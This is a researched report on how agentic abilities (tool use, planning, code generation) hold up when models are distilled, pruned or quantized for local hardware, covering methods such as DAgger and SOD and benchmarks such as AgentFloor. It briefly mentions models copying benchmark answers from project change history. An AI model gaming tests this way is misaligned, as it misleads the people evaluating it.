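# Which agentic capabilities survive distillation into small models on commodity hardware

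## What are agents, distillation and quantization?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop: the model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a program, receives the result, and chooses again until it stops. The most capable agents run in data centres, and customers reach them through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Smaller agents run on commodity hardware, meaning a laptop, a desktop or a single graphics card that an individual can buy. Developers shrink agents to that size mainly through distillation, which trains a small model on the behaviour of a large one, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the file is smaller. Both methods can make an agent less capable. How much ability it loses, and which abilities it loses first, matters to anyone who wants to run an agent privately. It also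 matters for oversight, because a provider can inspect requests sent to its own servers but not those processed entirely on someone else's laptop.

### The agent loop

A harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, runs the model's actions and manages the text it receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In one example, the function is "shell" and the argument is a command that prints the contents of a file. Because the model only produces text, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

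Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives an example in which a user asks the model to fix the failing tests in one file. The model calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. It reads the source file and the test file, makes an edit, and reruns the tests, which all pass. It then writes a message without a tool call, which ends the loop.

Many repairs go less smoothly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a project that relies on a function removed in a new release of a library. The agent substitutes what appears to be the function's replacement throughout the project. A test aimed at the problem passes, but the full test suite reveals a new failure. The agent then undoes the change, writes a small wrapper that preserves existing behaviour, and reruns all the tests, which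 now pass.

Every call in these examples requires tool use, because the model has to pick a function that exists, fill in the arguments in the right format and interpret the result. Only the edits require code generation. Planning is harder to identify. Codex gives the model a tool for writing and updating a plan, but most of the planning shows up in the order of the actions, such as reproducing the failure before editing anything, or rolling back a bad patch instead of adding more fixes on top of it. A model can have one of these abilities and lack another. For example, it may write correct code but put it in a malformed tool call, so the code never reaches the file.

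Luo and colleagues write the agent's position at step t as a history,

h_t = (q, o_0, a_0, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t),

where q is the task, each o an observation and each a an action. The agent draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the whole of h_t. An early misreading therefore stays in the input to every later decision, which is one reason to expect long tasks to be harder for a weak model than a string of short ones. The history also grows. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls for a single request and exhaust the context window, the most text the model can take in and produce at one go; the harness then replaces older material with a summary.

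An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Luo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which behaviour changed substantially when the harness changed but the model did not.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a student model on the output of a stronger teacher model. *MInTRL* (2026) distinguishes two forms. The student can match the teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word), or it can imitate text that the teacher wrote. Imitation needs only the text, so it works even with a closed model behind an API. For an agent, the text is usually a trajectory, the full record of one attempt at a task, including reasoning, actions and results. In on-policy distillation, which Qwen3's developers used at scale, the student makes the attempt and the teacher corrects or scores it. Luo and colleagues use the term more broadly to include a teacher's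 know-how that developers save as scripts or build into the harness. In the older, narrower sense, distillation changes the student's weights, and the student then works without the teacher.

### Quantization

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and "8B" in a model's name means it has about 8 billion of them. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) starts from a 16-bit copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that takes up about 15 GiB. Mixture-of-experts models use only a small share of their weights for any one token. The name Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, means roughly 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active for each token. The active count determines the computation per token, but the machine still has to store all 30 billion.

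Quantization replaces each weight w with a nearby value from a short list. The usual formula, in Kurt's notation, is

q = clip(round(w / s) + z, q_min, q_max)

and the software recovers an approximate weight when the model runs:

ŵ = s × (q − z).

Here s is the scale, the distance between neighbouring values on the list. The zero point z is the integer that represents zero. A bit width of b gives 2^b integers, and clipping moves anything outside their range to the nearest end.

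Suppose a weight is 0.234 and the largest weight in its block has a magnitude of 0.70. Four bits allow sixteen integers, from −8 to 7. With the zero point z set to 0, the scale s is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. Then 0.234 / 0.10 = 2.34, which rounds to 2. The recovered weight is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20, an error of 0.034.

A single outlier of 2.80 in the same block raises the scale to 0.40. The weight 0.234 then becomes 0.234 / 0.40 = 0.585, which rounds to 1 and is recovered as 0.40. The outlier has increased this weight's error almost fivefold, to 0.166. This is why practical formats give each small group of weights its own scale. Groups typically hold 32 to 128 weights, according to *BitLLM* (2026). A nonzero z helps when a block's weights aren't centered on zero. If they run from −0.30 to 1.20, then s = 0.10 and z = 3 map that range exactly onto the integers 0 to 15.

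Quantization error grows quickly as the number of bits falls. For weights between −a and a quantized to b bits, Kurt gives a step of about 2a / (2^b − 1) and an error variance of about one twelfth of the step squared. Going from four bits to two makes the step five times as wide and the variance 25 times as large. This variance measures only error in the weights, so it doesn't predict whether tool calls or code will degrade first.

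Most quantization happens after training. Developers can also train the model with the rounding in place, though *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) calls this difficult at low precision. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ are also applied after training, but they choose the quantized values to limit the loss of quality.

The labels on downloadable models mix number formats with file formats:

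| Label | Bits per weight | What the file holds |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | Floating-point numbers, a common release format |
| FP8 | 8 | Floating-point numbers with half as many bits |
| INT4 | 4, plus scales | One of 16 evenly spaced integers for each weight |
| GGUF Q4 (for example Q4_K_M) | About 4.5 | 4-bit integers in blocks, each with its own scale |
| GGUF Q2 (for example Q2_K) | Somewhat above 2 | The same idea with only four integers |

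GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a free program for running open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on ordinary computers. It is the closest thing to a standard for local use. *Llamas on the Web* (Levine, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counted 177,691 compatible models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026. The letter K in a format's name marks a newer family of formats that group weights into blocks of 256, divide those into blocks of 32, and quantize the scales as well. A final S, M or L means small, medium or large.

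The numbers in these names are approximate. Kurt lists Q3_K_S at about 3.44 bits per weight, but the file was 77.23% smaller than the 16-bit original, which is about 3.6 bits per weight, partly because llama.cpp leaves some components at higher precision. The term "4-bit" is even less precise because it also covers floating-point formats such as MXFP4, which OpenAI used for its open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Two studies of "4-bit models" may well have tested different formats.

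### Where small models come from

A developer can get a small model by training one at that size from the start, distilling one from a teacher, or pruning, which removes parts of a finished model. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fine-grained form of pruning that sets every weight below some threshold to zero, and a coarser one that removes whole channels and suits hardware better. Other developers delete entire layers. Unlike these methods, quantization keeps every parameter but stores its value less precisely, so a quantized 30B model still has 30 billion parameters but takes up a smaller file.

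Public models seldom fit just one of these descriptions. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of models that the French company Mistral made by pruning its Mistral Small 3.1 model, distilling from the original, and repeating both steps to reach smaller sizes. The Korean–English model in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) went through two rounds of pruning and distillation, with a half-sized intermediate model as an extra teacher. A Q4 copy of such a model is also quantized. Even a model that was small from the start may have been trained partly on text written by larger models.

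So a low score rarely has one identifiable cause. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tests Minitron, a public Llama 3.1 model whose makers removed half of it by cutting layers and then distilled from the unpruned version on about 94 billion tokens. After some further training in the study, Minitron kept 49.2% of the original performance on school mathematics problems and 34.3% on short Python tasks. The study treats this result only as suggestive, not as proof that distillation cannot repair heavy pruning, because Minitron differed from the study's controlled experiments in training data, choice of layers and other respects.

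### Benchmarks and what counts as surviving

Three benchmarks recur in research on agents. SWE-bench Verified has 500 human-reviewed problems from open-source Python projects. The agent must change the code so that it passes tests the agent cannot see. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name with 1,865 longer problems from 41 code repositories, some of which would take a professional hours or days. τ²-bench (also written tau2-bench), introduced in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), covers customer service in retail, air travel and telecoms. The agent uses tools and follows a written policy while another language model plays the customer.

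All of these benchmarks have flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In a further check, every frontier model tested could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes from memory. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied the answer from a project's change history. The weak point of τ²-bench is its simulated customer, which has an error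 rate of 40% in retail and 16% in telecoms, according to Barres and colleagues.

Broken tasks may distort a comparison between teacher and student less than a raw score, since they can lower both models' scores. Memorized answers are worse for the comparison because a teacher that has seen the fix scores above its real ability, and a student that has not seen it appears to have failed to learn something. The best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so "close to the frontier" means little unless the frontier model is named.

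Whether an ability "survives" distillation depends on which of two ratios one computes:

retention = student / teacher

transferred gain = (student − base) / (teacher − base)

Each term is a score on the same test, and "base" is the student model before distillation. Retention measures how close the small model comes to the large one. Transferred gain measures how much of the original gap the training closed. Some invented numbers show how far apart they can land:

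| | Base | Student | Teacher | Retention | Transferred gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 50 | 54 | 60 | 90% | 40% |
| Test B | 5 | 38 | 60 | 63% | 60% |

Retention was far higher on test A, but the student could already do most of that test before distillation. Distillation added only 4 points on test A, compared with 33 on test B. Retention and the student's raw score matter to someone choosing a model to run. Transferred gain is a better measure of whether a skill passes from teacher to student, but readers can't calculate it if a paper leaves out the base score.

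Transferred gain becomes erratic when the teacher and base model have similar scores. The airline part of τ²-bench has 50 tasks. If the base model solves 29 and the teacher 30, a student that solves 29 has a transferred gain of 0%, one that solves 30 has 100%, and one that solves 31 by luck has 200%. Luo and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report the raw scores, and to use transferred gain only where the teacher's lead is large enough to keep it stable. They also recommend giving the teacher and student the same tasks and starting conditions, and keeping the harness and budget fixed in any comparison meant to isolate the model's effect.

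A model that has only been quantized has no teacher, so transferred gain does not apply to it. The natural counterpart to retention is its score divided by the score of the same model at 16 bits.

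## How is an agent's behaviour taught to a smaller model?

The simplest method is to train the student to imitate the teacher's trajectories on a set of tasks. This works fairly well on short tasks. On longer ones, the student's mistakes lead to situations that the teacher's trajectories never covered, and many newer methods try to address this problem.

### Imitating successful trajectories

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, use the standard loss. For a task x and a teacher trajectory τ, it is

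L(θ) = −Σ_t log p_θ(r_t, a_t | x, τ_{<t}),

where r_t is the teacher's written reasoning at step t, a_t is its action, and τ_{<t} is everything that came before, including tool results. Training adjusts the student's weights θ so that the teacher's reasoning and actions become more probable.

The student reads the tool results but isn't trained to predict them. Suppose the teacher searches for a film's director, reads an encyclopedia article, and then searches for the director's birthplace. The student trains on the two queries and the reasoning around them, but the loss excludes the article, a technique called masking. Without masking, the student would also learn to reproduce text that a search tool can fetch. In *AgentTune* (2026), a 0.5B student scored 45.8% on CUAD, a benchmark of legal contracts, when tool results were masked in training, 4.8 points higher than without masking.

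Developers also have to decide which trajectories to keep. Kang and colleagues sampled one per question and discarded those with a wrong final answer. For coding tasks, the usual filter is whether the finished code passes its tests. But Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, found trajectories that passed every test even though the agent kept repeating itself. They removed any trajectory with the same action three times in a row, or with at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. This filter removed only 3.6% of the data for a 32B student, but training without it lowered the student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 40.0% to 36.4%.

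Luo and colleagues point out that strict filters also have a drawback, because keeping only clean successes can remove examples of recovery, such as a failed call followed by a corrected one.

*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a much stricter filter, meant to isolate cases where a tool made the difference. It started from 800 problems and failed attempts by Qwen3-4B without tools. The filter kept a trajectory only if all four continuations without the tool failed and at least three of four with it succeeded, which left 95 trajectories. In pilot experiments, training on whole trajectories still didn't reliably get the student to use tools. Search queries made up only a small fraction of the text, so most of the loss came from other tokens.

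### Agent distillation against reasoning distillation

Kang and colleagues tested whether small models learn better by copying a teacher's actions or just its reasoning. The teacher was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the students were the 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B models of the same family. The training tasks were 2,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 factual questions that each require two pieces of information. The agents could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and run Python code, for at most five steps. A comparison group of students learned from the same teacher's step-by-step solutions, which used no tools.

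The teacher solved 69.2% of a 500-problem mathematics test when it ran as an agent, compared with 79.2% when it simply reasoned step by step. Kang and colleagues noticed that with the reasoning prompt, the teacher usually started by setting out what the problem required, while as an agent it tended to start with something like "I will calculate the sum". Their first-thought prefix takes the opening step from a reasoning answer and has the teacher continue from there as an agent. The student doesn't need to be given the prefix because it learns from trajectories that already begin that way.

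Another technique, self-consistent action generation, is used while the student is running. The student writes eight candidate actions for each step. The harness runs them, discards any that crash, and picks one whose result agrees with the most others. If three candidates crash, three return 42 and two return 40, the agent continues with 42. This suits searches and calculations, which can be repeated without harm, but not actions like sending an email, because running every candidate could send it several times.

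The scores below are average percentages over eight benchmarks. Those in the agent-distillation column include the first-thought prefix. The transferred gain is calculated from that column and the teacher's score as an agent, 46.0.

| Student | Untrained, as agent | Reasoning distillation | Agent distillation | With eight candidates per step | Transferred gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.8 | 13.6 | 19.9 | 21.9 | 41% |
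| 1.5B | 7.9 | 21.2 | 29.1 | 30.5 | 56% |
| 3B | 21.2 | 27.7 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 53% |
| 7B | 36.5 | 33.5 | 42.3 | 42.6 | 61% |

The smallest student retains 43% of the teacher's score and the largest retains 92%, but much of that difference existed before training. The untrained 7B model already reached 79% of the teacher's score.

Kang and colleagues conclude that distilled agents match or beat reasoning-distilled models two to four times their size. The 0.5B agent scored 21.9 against 21.2 for the 1.5B reasoning-distilled model, and the 3B agent clearly beat the 7B one. The 7B agent also beat the 32B teacher, which scored 39.5 when reasoning without tools. The agents had a search engine and a Python interpreter, though. When the 1.5B reasoning-distilled model was also given retrieved documents, it scored 24.6 and overtook the 0.5B agent. The 1.5B and 3B agents still beat the next larger reasoning-distilled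 models when those received retrieved documents.

So a small model with tools can often replace a larger one without them, though Kang and colleagues write that their method doesn't directly improve core reasoning. The first-thought prefix helped on the hardest mathematics problems, but it also made students search less, perhaps because they had learned to start by stating facts from memory.

### Why imitation drifts

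Errors have little room to build up over five steps, but a software agent may need dozens. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting problem as covariate shift, meaning that the student is trained on situations the teacher reached but, once deployed, has to act in situations it reached itself. If the student misreads one file, the resulting history can be unlike anything in the training data, which makes its next action more likely to be wrong too.

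In the worst case, the number of errors grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose the student makes its first mistake with probability ε at each step, and then gets every later step wrong. Over T steps, it makes roughly εT²/2 errors on average. With ε at 1%, that is 0.5 errors in a 10-step task and 8 in a 40-step task. Real agents fall between this case and a student that recovers immediately from every mistake, which would average εT errors, or 0.1 in the 10-step task and 0.4 in the 40-step task.

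Lauffer and colleagues measured the drift on ten software problems, with 50 runs per model. They converted the history at each turn into a vector and compared the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with students already trained on its trajectories. The gap shrank a little until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept growing. The gap alone doesn't prove that the students were doing worse, since two sound approaches to a bug can also produce different histories.

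Li and colleagues compared the probabilities that a 4B student and its teacher assigned to the same tokens in histories the student had produced. Imitation initially cut the divergence between them from about 0.27 to 0.10. It rose to 0.126 with more training, so extra teacher trajectories did not eliminate the gap.

Imitation still raised the 4B student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 11.2% to 22.9%. Some of that gain came from learning to submit a solution at all, which the student did on 97.6% of tasks, up from 52.1%.

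### Correcting the student on its own path

One remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm from 2011. The student acts, the teacher shows what it would have done in the same situation, and the teacher's answer is added to the training data. In the version by Li and colleagues, the harness randomly runs either the student's action or the teacher's at each turn, and the probability of running the teacher's starts high and falls during training. The student trains on the teacher's choice either way.

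In theory, this method makes errors grow in proportion to the task's length rather than to its square. It raised the 4B student's score from 22.9% with imitation to 27.3%, and an 8B student's from 23.4% to 29.8%. It requires querying the teacher at every turn.

Lauffer and colleagues have the student start each task and the teacher take over at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug. The teacher then found it, wrote a fix and tested it. The student trains only on the teacher's turns. When they included the student's own turns in the loss, the 32B student scored 31.8%, barely above its 31.2% before this training.

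In on-policy distillation, the student makes the whole attempt, and the teacher scores each token y_t:

ℓ_t = log p_θ(y_t) − log p_T(y_t).

Here p_θ and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities given the same history. Training lowers the average of ℓ_t, which makes the student less likely to produce text that has a low probability under the teacher. This method gives feedback on every token but, unlike DAgger, requires the teacher's probabilities, which closed models often don't provide.

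Weak students are also a problem because the teacher ends up scoring attempts that failed early on. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) therefore starts with ordinary imitation, so that the student has basic agent skills before it explores. In Li and colleagues' experiments, plain on-policy distillation beat imitation by only half a point at 4B parameters and by 2.8 points at 8B.

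Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *SOD* that tools make the teacher's scores less reliable. In ordinary text, the student drifts from the teacher gradually, but a bad tool call abruptly adds an error message or a wrong result to the history. The teacher must then score a continuation of a history it would rarely have produced. In 800 sampled trajectories, the teacher's predictions grew more uncertain and erratic after such errors.

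SOD, or step-wise on-policy distillation, therefore gives less weight to steps where the two models disagree strongly:

1. The student attempts the task, and the teacher scores its tokens.
2. For each step k, the software computes d_k, the average absolute value of ℓ_t over the tokens in that step.
3. It multiplies the teacher's feedback on step k by a weight w_k.

Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the weight simplifies to

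w_k = min(d_1 / d_k, 1 + δ) for every step after the first,

with w_1 = 1. The setting δ limits how far a weight can rise above 1. If the disagreement over four steps is 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 1. The teacher's influence returns in full once the student is back on track. Ignoring the teacher after the first tool error worked much worse, with an average score of 31.9% for the larger student instead of 43.0%.

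The students were Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, and the teacher was a 4B model from the same family. All three models could run Python. The table gives average scores, in percent, on two years of the AIME mathematics competition, a science benchmark and a programming benchmark. The teacher averaged 61.6.

| Training method | 0.6B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 17.1 |
| Imitation | 9.0 | 25.9 |
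| Reinforcement learning | 11.3 | 25.4 |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 20.0 | 36.3 |
| SOD | 24.2 | 43.0 |

SOD beat imitation by 15 points for the smaller student and 17 for the larger. Zhong and colleagues report an improvement of up to 20.86%, but that is over plain on-policy distillation and amounts to 4.2 points. Imitation left the 0.6B model worse than before. Kang and colleagues' 0.5B student benefited from imitation, but it had hardly worked as an agent beforehand and its tasks were easier on average.

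Even with SOD, the transferred gain depended heavily on the student's size: it was 58% at 1.7B but only 24% at 0.6B. Replacing the 4B teacher with a stronger 14B one hurt the 0.6B student under plain on-policy distillation but helped it under SOD. Zhong and colleagues tested only Qwen3 models with a Python interpreter, so their results may not carry over to agents that browse the web or call other services.

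### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning rewards the student for solving the task, whether or not the teacher would have solved it the same way. A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The student attempts one task several times, and attempt i with reward r_i receives the score

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

GRPO makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing, so GRPO is a poor starting point for a weak model. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, GRPO alone left the 0.6B student slightly below its untrained score, and students trained this way eventually stopped using tools across multiple steps. Li and colleagues' 4B student gained only 0.4 points from GRPO, though the comparison with other methods isn't quite fair because GRPO used 293 tasks and the others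 had 2,338 available.

Distillation can train a student until some of its attempts succeed. SOD combines distillation and reinforcement learning in a single training run. Removing the reward lowered the 1.7B student's average from 43.0% to 40.8%, while removing the teacher's feedback lowered it to 25.4%. This is evidence for reinforcement learning alongside distillation, and a separate stage afterwards might add more or less. The students also benefited indirectly from reinforcement learning, because Zhong and colleagues had already improved the teacher with GRPO.

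### Students that learned only to reason

The students in these experiments copied teachers that used tools. DeepSeek took a different approach with the small models it distilled from R1, its reasoning model. According to *Agentic-R1* (2025), they learned from more than 800,000 distilled examples to produce long written reasoning. Dong and colleagues compared the 7B version with Qwen2.5-7B, and found large losses in agentic ability:

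| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | R1-distilled 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, average accuracy | 70% | 43.6% |
| Workflow generation, average F1 score | 44% | 20% |
| PDDL planning tasks, progress rate | 33% | 1% |

The workflow test asks a model to break a task into a graph of connected steps. The planning test measures how far the agent gets towards a goal, and even a 3B Qwen2.5 model with quantized weights made 23% progress.

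Dong and colleagues suggest two reasons. R1 had little training in tool use and practical tasks, so it had few agentic skills to pass on. A small model also has limited capacity, so making it better at mathematics leaves less room for function calling. They ran no experiment to separate these explanations. The comparison is also flawed because DeepSeek built the 7B student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialized in mathematics, which may have lacked some of the agentic ability before distillation.

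Later work fits the missing-training explanation better. *Agentic-R1* describes a student that learned from about 2,600 trajectories to choose between reasoning in text and running code, and did well on benchmarks that need both. It treats that much data as enough for models like R1-distilled 7B. If a 7B model lacked the capacity for both skills, 2,600 examples shouldn't have helped. But *Agentic-R1* also cautions that this is probably too little data to teach an entirely new strategy, so the training may mainly have brought out coding ability the model already had.

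Training on agentic data doesn't always repair the damage, though. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) took an 8B Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model and trained it on software-agent trajectories. The resulting model wrote so much before each tool call that it kept reaching its 64,000-token output limit before finishing the task. The cause looks more like a habit of writing too much than a lack of capacity.

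The same habit could explain an odd result from Dong and colleagues. On a test that requires very long answers, Qwen2.5-7B solved 61% of school mathematics problems and its R1-distilled counterpart solved almost none. A model trained to reason about mathematics should be able to solve them, so it may have failed on the length or format of the answer. The capacity explanation also fits poorly with their workflow results, in which the 1.5B R1-distilled model did better than the 7B and 8B ones.

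Capacity surely matters at some size, as the weak results for SOD's 0.6B student suggest. A clean test would train the same base model separately on reasoning, on agent trajectories and on a mixture of the two, at several model sizes. Until such a test is run, a high mathematics score is poor evidence that a distilled model can act as an agent.

### Keeping the teacher's knowledge outside the weights

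A developer can also teach the student without changing its weights. Luo and colleagues classify agent distillation by whether the teacher's knowledge ends up in the model, in artifacts or in the harness. Artifacts are things the agent can look up or run, such as notes, written procedures and tools. A debugging checklist in a file is an artifact, while software that blocks the agent from finishing until it has completed the checklist is part of the harness. The knowledge has to remain available without the teacher, so asking a stronger model for help during a task doesn't count as distillation.

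*AgentDistill* (Qiu, Juan and colleagues, 2025) transfers knowledge through tools that the teacher writes. The teacher used Claude Sonnet 4 to manage the work and GPT-4o to write the tools. It worked through 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and wrote a small program whenever it needed a tool. The researchers kept the programs that ran properly and came from correct solutions. A language model then rewrote these programs for general use, grouped similar ones and merged each group into a single tool. For example, a program that found bright areas in brain scans and another that analyzed the left hemisphere became one tool with adjustable settings.

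The students received the finished tools without any training. The table shows their accuracy before and after, in percent:

| Benchmark | Tools | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (arithmetic puzzles) | 1 | 21.7 → 64.0 | 72.7 → 79.7 | 99 |
| SLAKE (radiology images) | 13 | 49.3 → 59.3 | 61.0 → 67.7 | 66 |
| PathVQA (pathology images) | 9 | 46.7 → 50.0 | 53.0 → 55.3 | 52 |

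The arithmetic result is the most impressive, but it is a special case. The students called the same tool on every puzzle, so the tool probably did much of the solving. On PathVQA, Qwen3-8B already outperformed the teacher before it received any tools, so matching the teacher was an easy target. Qiu and colleagues also don't make clear whether the test questions overlapped with the 100 they used to build the tools.

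Tools have practical advantages over new weights because a developer can read them, test them, and give them to a different model without retraining it. But they need maintenance when the software they depend on changes, and the student still has to decide when to use a tool, which one to choose and what arguments to give it. On PathVQA, Qwen3-8B called at least one of the nine tools on 58.3% of the questions, while Llama 3.1 8B did so on 24.3%.

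## Can small models use tools reliably?

Open-weight models with 3 or 4 billion parameters can make a single, clearly specified tool call fairly reliably. They do much worse when they have to decide whether to use a tool, or when one call depends on the result of another. Training can close much of the gap to larger models. The harness causes some failures that look like a lack of ability.

### The parts of a tool call

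Suppose a user asks an agent to move tomorrow's meeting with Leo if it clashes with a dentist's appointment. The agent has to decide that it needs the calendar, choose the tool that searches events rather than the one that creates them, and fill in the date. It then has to read the results, check for an overlap, and, if there is one, put the ID of the right meeting into a second call. Each call must also be in a format the harness can parse, usually JSON, a common notation for structured data.

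No single study measures all of these parts across a wide range of model sizes, so the order in which they fail has to be inferred from several. Format is the main problem in the smallest models. In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) gave five models of 0.5B to 1.5B parameters 100 requests that named the tool and spelled out every argument. Each model answered every request twice, with different sampling settings. Of the 658 failures, 588 had no usable JSON, 27 named the wrong tool, 40 left out arguments, and 3 contained a wrong value. Three older models (Phi-1.5, Pythia and TinyLlama) produced 590 of the failures, so the totals are weak evidence about current models. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B are more informative. With the more predictable setting, 25 of its 100 replies had no usable JSON and the other 75 were all correct.

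Copying values out of a request is easier than working out what they should be. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes two models, of 600 million and 1 billion parameters, that often chose the right tool and argument but then wrote the wrong shell command. The paper also found that mentioning something tool-like in a prompt was nearly enough to make either model call a tool, whatever the user had asked for.

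Deciding whether to call a tool is hard for larger models too. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that six open-weight models of 3B to 120B and one closed frontier model all misjudged when a tool was necessary or useful. *AuditKIT* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models of 7B and 14B on questions from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calls. The two performed similarly when a call was necessary. The 14B model more often declined requests that no tool could answer, but the uncertainty intervals overlapped. Models also fail to call tools they need. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), omitting a required tool accounted for 73% to 87% of the selection errors made by three Qwen2.5 models of 3B and 7B.

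The training data is part of the problem. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that filtering the refusals in public training data one way taught a small model not to call tools, while filtering them another way taught it not to decline.

Reading a tool's output is another weak point. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) altered the tool descriptions, the user's request, the tool's output or the software environment in 15,456 tests of seven models. Altering the output hurt performance most.

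As models shrink, they seem to get worse first at judging whether to call a tool and at handling the result. They can still choose a tool and write a valid call at smaller sizes, and lose these abilities mainly below about 2B parameters.

### From one call to several

The most systematic test of tool use by small models is *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), a set of 30 tasks in six tiers. *AgentFloor* tested 16 open-weight models, from 0.27B to 32B parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 16,542 scored runs. Every task uses the same eight tools, which search for records, look one up, read an attribute, list options, check a constraint, compare records, compute a value and submit a decision. The tools work on a small made-up database, so the data can't change between runs and the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

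A run passes only if the final answer is correct and the agent made the required calls. It fails if the agent invents a tool, repeats an identical call or stops without an answer. The harness accepts calls only through each model's built-in tool-calling format and does not repair malformed ones.

The table below shows the first five tiers. The scores for gemma4:26b, a Google model and the best open-weight one overall, come from 45 runs per tier, as do those for GPT-5. The averages are calculated from the published scores of all 16 open-weight models.

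| Tier | What the agent must do | gemma4:26b | GPT-5 | Average of 16 models | Smallest model that clears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Follow instructions without tools | 100% | 80% | 72% | 4B, at the 80% bar |
| A | Make one tool call | 100% | 98% | 72% | 3B, at the 80% bar |
| B | Use one call's output in a second | 73% | 82% | 57% | 2B, at the 70% bar |
| C | Choose the next step based on a result | 53% | 51% | 23% | None |
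| D | Combine several sources that conflict | 40% | 42% | 13% | None |

Overall, gemma4:26b averaged 60.0% and GPT-5 averaged 59.6%, including the sixth tier, long-horizon planning, where GPT-5 was ahead. These scores are equivalent within the 10-point margin that Karmakar and Chatterjee set in advance, as are the scores for single calls. For tiers B, C and D taken separately, 45 runs were too few to tell whether the models are equivalent. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and is no longer at the frontier, so the result doesn't show that a 26B model matches the best systems of 2026.

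GPT-5's 80% on the tier without tools probably understates its ability. All nine failures were on one task, summarizing an incident, where it paraphrased the source in technical terms that the automatic keyword check didn't recognize. Because smaller models passed the task, Karmakar and Chatterjee conclude that their harness wasn't at fault. But a keyword check favours models that copy the original wording.

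A model passes a tier at a given threshold when the lower end of its score's 95% confidence interval reaches that threshold. The 2B Qwen3.5 model scored 80% on two-call chains, with an interval of 73% to 86%, so it passed at the 70% threshold. No open-weight model passed that tier at 80%, and none passed branching or synthesis even at 60%.

These intervals are probably too narrow. They are calculated as if all 125 runs were independent, but a tier has only 25 different prompts (five tasks with five wordings each). Most of the scores are multiples of 4%, as one would expect if repeated runs of the same prompt nearly always ended the same way. With 25 independent results, a score of 80% would have an interval of roughly 61% to 91%, and the 2B model would no longer clear the 70% bar. The same model scored only 68% on single calls, which should be easier than chains, so its success on tier B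 may partly reflect the particular tasks.

The open-weight models were probably also quantized. Karmakar and Chatterjee ran them with Ollama, a program for running models locally, and do not state the precision. Ollama lists downloads of 16 to 19 GB for gemma4:26b, which has 25.2 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, the file would be about 50 GB. The smaller size fits 4-bit weights with some components at higher precision. A user's Hugging Face page, *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT QAT Q4_0*, lists two other Gemma 4 downloads from Ollama as Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format. The scores are therefore most likely those of quantized models, and they don't show how much quantization reduced performance. The 26B model is also a mixture of experts, with only 3.8 billion active parameters.

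### Why branching is harder than chaining

The largest drop in the table is between tiers B and C. The average fell by 34 points, and Qwen3-14B went from 84% to 16%.

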